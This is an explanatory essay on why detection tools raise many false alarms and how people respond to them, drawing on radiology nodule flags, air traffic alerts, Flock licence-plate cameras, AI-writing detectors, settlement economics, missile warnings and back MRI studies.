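Catching every nodule would barely change the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all flags come from clear scans. Cutting the error rate on clear scans from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 48%, still less than half.

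A flag is evidence of a nodule even when it is probably wrong. The tool flags 90% of nodules and 10% of clear scans, so a flag multiplies the odds of a nodule by nine. That raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in the test set, but only from 1:99 to 1:11 in the hospital.

A brochure's claim that the tool is 90% accurate holds in the hospital too, where the tool is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 scans. But 8,910 of those are clear scans that it didn't flag, which nobody has a reason to recheck. The radiologist notices the flags, and there is a 42% chance that her first ten are all wrong. If she thought 90% accuracy meant that 90% of flags were correct, she would put the chance of such a run at one in ten billion. She could reasonably conclude that the software was broken or the brochure dishonest. Unless the tool or the mix of patients changes, her flags will be wrong just as often in the fifth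 year, but by then she will expect most of them to be wrong.

In air traffic control, false or unnecessary alarms can outnumber useful ones. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimates relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they probably include some correct alerts about aircraft that a controller had already dealt with. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports that 313 of one system's 315 conflict alerts were false.

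### Why designers accept so many false alarms

Most early alarms are false partly because of base rates and partly because of how readily designers set the tool to raise a flag. Detection software typically gives each case a score and flags the cases above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more nodules but also flags more clear scans.

The best threshold depends on the harm done by missing a nodule, M, and the harm done by flagging a clear scan, F. Suppose a borderline scan has a probability p of containing a nodule. Leaving it unflagged does p × M harm on average, while flagging it does (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore better whenever p is greater than F/(F + M), and the designer should lower the threshold until the borderline scan has exactly that probability.

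If a missed nodule and a false alarm are equally harmful, the cut-off for flagging a scan is a 50% chance of a nodule. If a missed nodule is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 5%, and the designer should flag borderline scans even though 19 in 20 of them are clear. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short fable, describes this situation. The boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf, the villagers find none, and they call him an alarmist. He protests that he never said there was a wolf, and that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed wolf.

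The next table applies the rule to the nodule tool in the hospital. It assumes the standard model in signal detection theory, in which the tool's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for clear scans and one with a higher average for scans with nodules.

| Cost of a missed nodule | Correct flags | False flags | Nodules missed | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 30 | 10 | 70 | about 75% |
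| 19 times a false alarm | 74 | 268 | 26 | 22% |
| 99 times a false alarm | 90 | 990 | 10 | 8% |

The software tells nodules from blood vessels equally well in all three rows, and only the threshold differs. The original setting, where 8% of flags are correct, is best if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 19 times as bad, that setting is too sensitive, and the hospital would do better to miss 16 more nodules and avoid about 720 false flags.

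Designers in safety-critical industries tend to set alarm thresholds very low. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach and describe systems that raise an alarm at the slightest deviation from normal. A maker may also have a financial reason to set a low threshold, since it could be sued over a missed cancer, while the hospital pays for the follow-up scans after a false alarm.

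The calculation also assumes that the radiologist will respond to the thousandth flag as she did to the first. Suppose she acts on every flag at the middle setting, but at the most sensitive setting she gets tired of them and acts on only four in five, chosen roughly at random. She then catches 72 nodules, compared with 74 at the middle setting, so the lower threshold wastes more follow-up scans and finds fewer nodules. Whether a low threshold is wise therefore depends partly on how people react to false alarms.

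### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

Using an alarm involves two responses: acting when it sounds and attending to other work while it is silent. The engineer Joachim Meyer called these compliance and reliance, using "reliance" more narrowly than usual. In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are clear. In the hospital, that share is 8,910 out of 8,920, or 99.9%, despite the tool's false flags.

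The cry-wolf effect is the loss of people's first response to a warning after a false alarm. Breznitz studied it in a long series of experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). The first ones used a simple threat and measured how a false alarm changed people's fear. Breznitz found this effect fairly strong and reliable. Later experiments varied the probability of the threat and the pacing of the warnings, or let people protect themselves, sometimes under time pressure. Breznitz also tried to restore a warning's credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarm.

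Later researchers asked how often an alarm has to be right before people act on it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) review two early studies of this question in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but slowly when only 25% were. In the same year, Bliss and colleagues reported that most participants used probability matching, responding to alarms about as often as the alarms were right. Bliss had already looked for this habit in 138 students for a 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*.

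Probability matching means responding to alarms as often as they are correct. When most alarms are false and users can't tell which are correct, this leads to more wrong decisions than ignoring every alarm. For example, if 30% of alarms are correct, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

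In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm went off when it detected a faulty container. The students had to decide whether to send the container back while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The groups differed only in how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another. The researchers told participants these figures after a practice round, which removed most of the uncertainty that a new user would have.

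By the second block of trials, participants responded to about 16% of alarms when one in ten was correct, and to nearly all of them when at least seven in ten were. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were correct, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost all. A right decision gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy whenever fewer than half were correct. Many of the participants who ignored nearly all alarms were therefore using a good strategy, and those who kept responding to some did worse under the experiment's scoring.

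One false alarm can be enough to slow people down if it comes first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people in a driving simulator three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. The first alert was false for half of them, and the second was false for the rest. Drivers who began with a false alert held up the next emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. At the third alert, which was true for everyone, the delays were 4.0 and 3.6 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. A weakly held first opinion would change in this way, falling sharply after one failure and recovering after one success. However, each driver had only one false alert, far fewer than the radiologist.

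### Whether false alarms also spoil the silence

If a tool rarely misses a problem, a rational user should keep trusting its silence, however many false alarms it raises. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people do this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. Over 80 trials, half of them with a real failure, one of these imperfect alarms caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

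| | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond after a true alarm | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| True alarms acted on | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| The alarm's own errors accepted | none to accept | 35% | 5% |

False alarms made participants slower to respond to alarms, although they still acted on 93% of true ones. Misses did not weaken their response. Dixon and colleagues suggest that participants were checking the gauge before they agreed with an alarm, so the cry-wolf effect here made people hesitate but rarely made them ignore alarms.

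The joystick task measured the other response, because anyone who kept looking at the gauge while the alarm was silent would steer worse. Both groups with imperfect alarms steered worse before any alarm had sounded. The average error was 182 in the group whose alarm missed failures and 243 in the group with false alarms, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. But the false-alarm group had no reason to watch the gauge during silence, since its alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are worse than misses because they damage both responses, while misses damage only one.

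They offer several explanations. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may lower a person's opinion of the whole system. Frequent alarms may also be distracting, or people may have looked at the gauge early to be ready to judge the next alarm. Looking early would have been reasonable, because this alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, within seconds of the start, and was wrong 44% of the time. Silence usually meant that an alarm of doubtful value was about to sound. The finding may not apply to a nodule tool that behaves very differently, leaving 89% of scans unflagged.

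Manzey and colleagues did not find the same spillover. In the three groups where the green light was most trustworthy, participants almost always accepted it, even though the share of false alarms varied widely between the groups. Misses had a stronger effect. Once participants could check containers themselves, they did so significantly more often when the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%.

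Whether false alarms are worse than misses also depends on how much harm each error does. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, made nearly the opposite recommendation for cockpit traffic alerts. They found that a system with four false alarms for every miss helped pilots, and argued for accepting more false alarms because systems prone to misses are harmful. Across the experiments, false alarms weakened people's response to alarms when they had little other information. It is much less certain how false alarms affect people's trust that no alarm means no problem.

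### Where the cry-wolf effect does not appear

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts, of which 45% were false. The rate varied from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

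This evidence is important because it comes from professionals doing their real work, but it has limits. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version of the study, reports that the comparison covered five facilities, so few that it could have missed a moderate effect. More than half of the alerts were correct, compared with 8% for the nodule tool. The controllers also already knew their system, so the study provides little evidence about how they responded in their first months.

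The main explanation may be that controllers can see both aircraft on their radar screens, so they don't have to guess whether an alert is true. Manzey and colleagues produced the same result in the laboratory by letting 80 new participants check a container before deciding. The check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Even when only one alarm in ten was correct, participants checked most alarms, and none ignored 90% or more. When the check took about 14 seconds, only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. A fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload did affect how people responded. Checking may therefore give the least protection in a busy department.

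Something similar may explain a puzzling result in Song and Wolfe's *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026). In their first experiment, drivers watched dashcam clips that all contained a hazard, and pressed a key to show which side it was on. Beeps made them respond faster, even when the beeps began a tenth of a second after the hazard did. In the second experiment, half the clips contained no hazard. For one group, 80% of the beeps accompanied a real hazard, and for the other, 50% did. The beeps did not measurably change how quickly or accurately either group detected hazards.

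The drivers in the 50% group were right to ignore the beeps. Half of all clips contained a hazard, and a beep did not make one more likely. In the 80% group a beep was useful information, so ignoring it looks like a mistake. Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session. Their participants heard at least 20, while earlier simulator studies that found warnings helpful had eight or fewer.

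But a limit on the number of false alarms can't be the whole answer. When 70% of the alarms in the chemical plant were correct, participants got about 18 false ones per 100 containers and still responded to nearly all alarms. Those participants had no other information, whereas the drivers could see the road and located about 93% of hazards correctly. A warning that arrives just as the hazard becomes visible adds little for an attentive driver. Song and Wolfe note that beeps might help more when drivers are distracted or the hazard is hard to see.

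The evidence on public warnings is split. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that, over time, people become less likely to act on warnings for hazards with many false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual rate of false tornado warnings did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents' estimates of the rate were unrelated to the true figure, and they thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Someone who hears a siren and sees no tornado may never learn whether one touched down ten miles away, and a false alarm they don't know was false gives them no reason to lose confidence in warnings.

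Other reasons for ignoring a warning can look like distrust. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) mentions residents who would not evacuate because of travel costs, dangerous roads or fear of looting. Some of them may have completely believed the forecast.

### When ignoring an alarm is the right decision

Users can apply the designer's rule too. Acting on a flag is better than ignoring it when the chance that the flag is correct exceeds F/(F + M), where F is now the harm of acting needlessly and M is still the harm of a miss. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and a flag that is correct 8% of the time is not worth acting on. If missing a nodule is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan, the cut-off falls to 5%, and the same flag is worth acting on.

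Taking a close look at the neighbouring images can be better than either ignoring a flag or ordering a follow-up scan. Suppose an unnecessary scan counts as a loss of 1 unit, a missed nodule as 19, and a close look as 0.2, and that the close look always shows whether the flag is right. Ignoring a flag then loses 1.6 units on average (8.3% of 19), ordering a scan for every flag loses 0.9, and taking a close look loses 0.2. The close look is therefore the best choice, even though it will usually confirm that the flag was wrong. If a missed nodule counted as a loss of only 1 unit, ignoring the flag would be best, because it would lose only 0.08 on average.

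Manzey and colleagues call their participants' constant checking of poor alarms "over-checking", because it took time away from ordering supplies. The experiment's scoring supports this only for the worst alarm. When half the alarms or fewer were correct, participants who could check placed about 14 fewer orders per block than those who could not, and lost 21 points as a result. When one alarm in ten was correct, a block contained about four real faults among 42 alarms, and catching them instead of ignoring them gained only 17 points. When three in ten were correct, it gained about 56. Checking nearly everything was therefore close to the best policy when one alarm in ten was correct, and clearly right when three in ten were.

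People can also underuse a tool that is more accurate than they are. Wiczorek and Meyer designed a sorting task in which students working alone would be right about 80% of the time, then gave some of them an aid that was right 90% of the time. These students would have done best to follow the aid, but without feedback they relied on it too little. They trusted it only about as much as they trusted themselves.

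A justified habit of ignoring alarms becomes an error when it spreads to cases it does not fit. Diack and colleagues warn that if a system's false conflict alerts sound the same as its other alarms, controllers may start to disregard the other alarms too. The habit can also outlast the conditions that justified it. If the radiologist has learned to dismiss the nodule tool's flags and then moves to a clinic for heavy smokers, where 10% of scans contain a nodule, half of the flags there will be correct.

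## How different expectations of a tool lead to disputes

In the examples so far, the radiologist has mostly decided for herself what to do about a flag. But some tools flag people, who then have their own opinions of the tool. For example, a police camera may mark a driver's car as stolen, or a university's software may mark a student's essay as written by AI.

The officer may know that the camera reads most plates correctly, while the driver knows that she bought the car. The officer would normally need some other reason to suspect her, but once the camera flags her car, she has to show that a machine she knows nothing about has made a mistake, even if the law still presumes her innocent. If the flag is wrong, the officer loses a few minutes, while the driver may end up in handcuffs. Volunteers on the curl software project complained of a similar imbalance when strangers sent them mistaken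 AI-generated bug reports.

### When the two sides can settle

Economists have a standard explanation of why some disputes settle and others go to trial. It also fits disputes over AI flags if we treat whoever acts on the flag as the accuser and the person flagged as the accused. *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) assumes that both sides care only about money and that negotiating costs nothing. They settle whenever some payment would leave both better off than they expect to be after a trial.

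Suppose the accused must pay the accuser 100 if a hearing upholds the flag, and the hearing costs each side 15. An accuser who thinks he has an 80% chance of winning expects to gain 80 less 15, so he won't settle for less than 65. If the accused thinks he has only a 30% chance, she expects to lose 30 plus 15, so she will offer at most 45.

| Estimates of the accuser's chance | Least he accepts | Most she offers | Result |
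|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser 80%, accused 30% | 65 | 45 | Hearing |
| Accuser 60%, accused 40% | 45 | 55 | Settlement between 45 and 55 |

Settling saves the two sides a combined 30 in costs, so they can agree on a payment as long as his estimate is no more than 30 percentage points above hers. Neither estimate has to be correct, so two people who both think the flag has an even chance of being right will settle whether or not it does.

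Learning therefore reduces disputes even if the tool never improves. Suppose a hearing always finds the truth, so that the accuser's chance of winning is the chance that the flag is right. His belief starts at Beta(16,4) and hers at Beta(6,14), which give the estimates of 80% and 30%. If both then learn the outcomes of the same n flags, the gap between their estimates is 10/(20+n), whatever those outcomes are. After 14 flags it is just under 30 points. If seven of the 14 were right, he would accept as little as 52.6 and she would offer up to 53.2, so they could settle. With ten times as much at stake and the same costs, their estimates would have to be within three points of each other, which would take 314 flags. If he learns from the maker's tests while she learns from news stories about wrongful arrests, they may never agree.

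Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, added an account of why the estimates differ. As Klerman and Lee explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), each side sees the facts with some random error and judges how likely they are to fall on the plaintiff's side of the legal line. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the line and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning and the defendant estimates 16%. If both think the plaintiff's case is hopeless, the same size of disagreement about the facts gives estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%. With 100 at stake and costs of 15 a side, the first pair would go to a hearing and the second would settle.

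The flags people dispute are therefore likely to be borderline, so anyone who judges a tool by them gets a distorted picture. Klerman and Lee report that a large body of evidence confirms that cases reaching trial are not a random sample of disputes. There is only modest support for Priest and Klein's more famous prediction that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of their trials.

### Where the model fails

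Fewer disputes do not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. If hearings always upheld the tool's result, both sides would put the accuser's chance of winning near 100% and settle for between 85 and 115, even if the accused had done nothing. Fear of a large loss can also lead the accused to settle. If losing would cost her 300, perhaps because it would end her career, she would pay up to 105 to avoid a hearing she thinks she has a 70% chance of winning.

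Settlements can also slow learning. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice cases settle out of the public record, so other doctors and patients cannot learn from them how reliable a tool was. Settlements may also weaken the incentive to be careful, since a defendant who settles expects to pay less than at a trial (Shavell, 2026). A police force that can settle complaints about wrongful stops cheaply has less reason to check whether its tool's flags are correct.

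Often one side knows something that the other does not, and most economists now use models that allow for this. For example, a student knows whether she wrote her essay, but the university doesn't, and better figures on its detector's error rate would not settle whether this particular student is honest. Other parties cannot bargain at all, such as a driver at the roadside, who cannot offer the officer money to drop the matter.

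Two people may also agree on how often a tool's alerts are correct and still disagree about what to do. Suppose 29% of a camera's alerts are correct, and the police count a loss of 9 for letting a wanted car go and a loss of 1 for a needless stop. An officer who considers only these losses should stop a car whenever the chance that it is wanted exceeds 10%, so he should act on every alert. Someone who also counts a loss of 20 to the driver for a needless stop would raise the cut-off to 70%, and so would never stop a car on an alert alone. They disagree about how much the driver's loss should count, so more data about the camera would not resolve the dispute.

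### Licence plate alerts in Roseville

The figure of 29% comes from Roseville, California, where Flock Safety cameras photograph passing cars and software compares their plates with a "hotlist" of plates linked to thefts and other serious crimes. The Roseville Police Department counted 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen or felony vehicles, of which 416 (29%) were correct and 1,011 (71%) were misreads (Dellinger, 2026, *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time*).

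The department reports that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether the car is still wanted. An officer then has to see the plate itself and read it back to the dispatcher. A quick check makes an unreliable alarm tolerable, as it did for the air traffic controllers who could see both aircraft. It also means that most errors create work for the police instead of affecting drivers.

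The police and the vendor, Flock, disagree about how well the software performs. Dellinger reports that Flock called the 71% figure a "mischaracterization" because it covered only alerts linked to felonies. The company also blamed older hardware and cameras that Roseville had mounted higher and farther from the cars than Flock recommends. In Flock's own tests under optimal conditions, the software read more than 96% of plates correctly. Flock said it had confirmed with Roseville that performance had improved significantly, but the police dispute this.

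Both percentages could be right. Suppose a million cars pass and the software misreads 4% of the plates, or 40,000. If one misread in 400 happens to match a plate on the hotlist, there will be 100 false alerts. If 42 listed cars also pass, the software will read about 40 of them correctly. It would then have read 96% of all plates correctly, but 100 of its roughly 140 alerts, or 71%, would be false. The two sides are partly arguing about which figure matters, and the share of false alerts is the one that matters to an officer deciding whether to stop a car. A count of recent alerts could settle the simpler question of whether the cameras have improved.

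Elsewhere, police have wrongly stopped, detained or arrested people after a Flock alert. Dellinger cites at least 27 such cases, collected by the Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm. In one of them, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a motoring writer for days and then detained him and his wife because of a misread plate on a test car (Institute for Justice, 2026). The list includes only known cases, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

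Better cameras would not prevent all of these stops. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes an inspector general's report on the Los Angeles police. The report found 161 alerts in two months of 2025 where the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. A driver stopped after such an alert has good reason to call it false, even though the camera's maker can truthfully say its product worked.

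### AI-writing detectors and accused students

A lecturer cannot tell who wrote an essay by looking at it, the way an officer can read a licence plate. AI-writing detectors estimate this from patterns in the words. Unlike a plagiarism checker, they cannot provide an original text as proof. A student who denies using AI therefore has to produce drafts, notes or other evidence of how she worked.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI-writing detector in August 2023. Turnitin had put the detector's false positive rate at 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in the previous year, so even that rate could have led to about 750 wrong accusations. The risk was also higher for some students. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors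 wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

Some detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on longer passages. This may prolong disputes for a while, because an accused student can cite the results from 2023 while the vendor cites those from 2025. Both may be right about the detectors tested, but neither set of results describes the version the university is using.

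The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Some students waited months for a decision. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating, and stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. In early 2026 a New York judge overturned Adelphi University's finding of misconduct against a student whose essay Turnitin's software had flagged.

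Turnitin advises universities not to punish students based on its score alone. But a university can offer a lighter penalty to a student who confesses, which works like a settlement. An innocent student might accept if she expects the panel to trust the software.

### Radiologists who disagree with AI

When a radiologist wrongly dismisses an AI tool's flag, the patient suffers most of the harm. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a scan had found a nodule in their lung. In one version, the AI tool recommended more imaging immediately and the radiologist recommended another scan in six months. Only 48% of participants chose the radiologist's option, compared with 63–65% in the other versions, including one where the radiologist recommended more imaging and the tool did not.

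Choosing more imaging was reasonable, since the tool estimated the risk of cancer at 5–15% and the radiologist at 1–2%, and participants did not know which was more reliable. But they rated this radiologist 6.8 out of 10 as a provider, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups, although they had no evidence that she was wrong. People who generally want as much treatment as possible agreed more strongly with a radiologist who went beyond the tool's advice, while those who prefer to avoid treatment agreed less. Better knowledge of the tool's accuracy would probably not remove that difference.

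Jurors consider a case after the harm has happened. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how researchers at Brown and elsewhere gave more than 1,300 people one of two invented malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff.

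| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct flag clearly hurt the radiologist's defence. Telling people that half of the tool's flags are wrong removed this effect in the brain bleed case but made less difference in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that people assume AI is always right until told otherwise.

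A 50% error rate may not excuse the radiologist, because a flag that is often wrong can still be worth acting on when a missed diagnosis is much worse than an unnecessary test. Some participants may simply have concluded that the tool was poor.

Real jurors also see a biased sample of flags. Radiologists are not sued for correctly dismissing false flags, so the flags that reach court are mostly those that proved right. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to forgive a specialist for missing it. Lawsuits can also begin while doctors are still learning to use a new technology. In Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, the first suit over MRI came in 1987, four years after its introduction, while the first over ultrasound took more than ten years.

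Disagreement about whether jurors will hear the error rate can also affect settlements. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer thinks they won't and puts the chance of winning at 73%, while the defence thinks they will and puts it at 49%. With 100 at stake and legal costs of 15 a side, the plaintiff expects to net 58 from a trial and the defence expects to pay 64, so they can still settle for an amount in between. If much more were at stake and the costs were the same, they could not settle.

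How a radiologist uses the tool also affects whether jurors blame her for a missed diagnosis. Penn State reports that in a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it. When she had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 53% faulted her, even though she missed the bleed in both versions.

Doctors judge each other in a similar way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked German physicians and members of the public in Germany and the US about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. All three groups considered it less reasonable to reject AI advice that matched standard care than to accept it, but this may partly reflect disapproval of departing from standard care. Comparing two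 doctors who both gave a non-standard dose avoids this problem. On a seven-point scale, the American public rated the decision 5.16 if the AI system had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. German physicians showed a similar difference, but the German public did not.

All of these participants read short written cases, without lawyers, witnesses or a jury's discussion. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that real precedents are still scarce. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may order a follow-up scan for a flag she believes is wrong, which worries the patient and leaves someone else to pay for the scan. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products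 perform. Disclosing performance would give both sides of a dispute the same evidence to learn from.

### New missile warning systems

Operators of missile warning systems have had to judge an unfamiliar tool within minutes. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station at Thule, Greenland, detected the Moon rising over Norway and reported a missile attack to air defence headquarters in Colorado. The warning indicated 99.9% certainty, according to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013). Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian second-in-command, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He was in New York, which made an attack seem unlikely.

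On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. The system had entered service the year before. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the alarm.

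Both officers distrusted the warnings, but each also had evidence that did not come from his system. The very low base rate of nuclear attacks supported their doubts too. But if the missiles had been real, those doubts would have used up minutes needed for a response. Neither system had ever detected a real attack, which would have helped show how much to trust it. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even.

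## What MRI showed before anyone knew what was normal

Most of the abnormalities that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) showed were real, unlike the attacks that the missile warning systems reported. The problem for doctors was that for years nobody knew how many healthy people had the same abnormalities.

An MRI scanner surrounds the patient with a strong magnetic field and sends in pulses of radio waves. Hydrogen nuclei, most of them in the body's water and fat, absorb some of this energy and release it as faint radio signals. The signals vary by tissue, and a computer turns them into pictures of thin slices of the body. The pictures show soft tissues that barely appear on ordinary X-rays, such as the brain, tendons and the discs between the bones of the spine. Hospitals started using MRI in the early 1980s, and by the end of the decade doctors were ordering it more and more often for back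 pain.

Early research focused on whether MRI could find damage in people who were already ill. *Abnormal Magnetic-Resonance Scans of the Lumbar Spine in Asymptomatic Subjects* (Boden, Davis and colleagues, 1990) cites several reports that MRI detected damaged discs at least as well as computed tomography (CT), which builds up slices from X-rays. Some researchers wanted MRI to replace myelography, in which doctors inject dye around the spinal nerves before taking X-rays. These comparisons mainly measured sensitivity and could not show how often a damaged disc turns up in someone whose back feels fine.

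### Back scans of people without back pain

Each spinal disc is a cushion with a soft centre and a tough outer ring. In a herniated or "slipped" disc, some of the material pushes out beyond the bones, where it may press on a nerve and cause pain in the back or leg. Surgeons can remove that material. When a scan shows a herniated disc in a patient with this kind of pain, the disc seems the obvious cause.

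Doctors already had reason to be careful, because researchers had found abnormalities when they used three older tests on people who had never had back pain or sciatica (pain running down the leg). The abnormalities appeared in 24% of myelograms, 36% of CT scans and 37% of discograms (X-rays taken after dye is injected into the disc). The CT figure came from a 1984 study by Wiesel and colleagues, in which about half of the participants aged 40 or over had an abnormal scan. The specialists who read those scans agreed completely on only 11% of them, so some of the abnormalities may have been misreadings.

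Boden and colleagues, a team that included Wiesel, knew of no such figures for MRI and set out to produce them. They recruited 67 people aged 20 to 80 through newspaper advertisements. They excluded anyone who had ever had sciatica, or back pain that lasted more than 24 hours or kept them off work. They mixed the volunteers' scans with those of 33 patients who had either a herniated disc or spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal that holds the spinal nerves. Three neuroradiologists read all 100 scans without knowing whose they were.

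On average, the readers judged 19 of the 67 volunteers (28%) to have a substantial abnormality. The rate was about 20% among people under 60 and 57% among those 60 or over. Sixteen of the 19 had a herniated disc and three had stenosis. Lesser changes were more common. About a third of the volunteers under 40, and 13 of the 14 who were 60 or over, had at least one degenerated disc, which had lost height and looked dark on the scan.

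The patients' results suggest that MRI usually showed anatomy correctly. In 32 of the 33, the MRI findings matched the surgeons' diagnosis during the operation. This somewhat overstates MRI's accuracy, because Boden and colleagues had chosen patients whose scans already showed a clear abnormality that fitted their symptoms. Still, given how often the scans matched the surgical findings, the discs that looked herniated on the volunteers' scans probably were.

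Boden and colleagues avoided calling the volunteers' abnormal scans false positives because nobody had operated to check the discs. If the discs were herniated, these were incidental findings. A scan could correctly show a herniated disc and still mislead a doctor who was looking for the cause of a patient's pain.

The baseline greatly affects the answer to that second question. Suppose 100 people see a doctor about back pain, and a herniated disc is the cause in 10 of them. The scan shows all 10. If the other 90 have herniated discs as often as Boden's volunteers did, it will also show about 22 herniated discs that aren't causing the pain. Only 10 of the 32 herniated discs would be worth operating on. A doctor who had never seen a healthy person's scan would have little reason to doubt the other 22. Boden and colleagues warned that operating based on a scan alone "could be the first step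 toward disaster."

Jensen and colleagues (1994), in *Magnetic resonance imaging of the lumbar spine in people without back pain*, repeated the study with 98 people. Two readers assessed their scans, which were mixed with scans from 27 patients with back pain. The readers also graded the discs more finely. A bulge extends evenly all the way round, a protrusion sticks out unevenly or in one place, and an extrusion sticks out further. Of the 98 people, 52% had at least one bulge, 27% a protrusion and 1% an extrusion, while 36% had normal discs at every level. Jensen and colleagues concluded that a bulge or protrusion in someone with back pain may often be a coincidence.

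An editorial in the same issue, *Magnetic resonance imaging of the lumbar spine* (1994), noted that doctors cannot give a definite diagnosis to up to 85% of patients with low back pain. Many patients and doctors are therefore looking for an explanation. If nearly two-thirds of healthy people have an abnormal disc, a scan will usually show something that could explain the pain, whether or not it is the cause.

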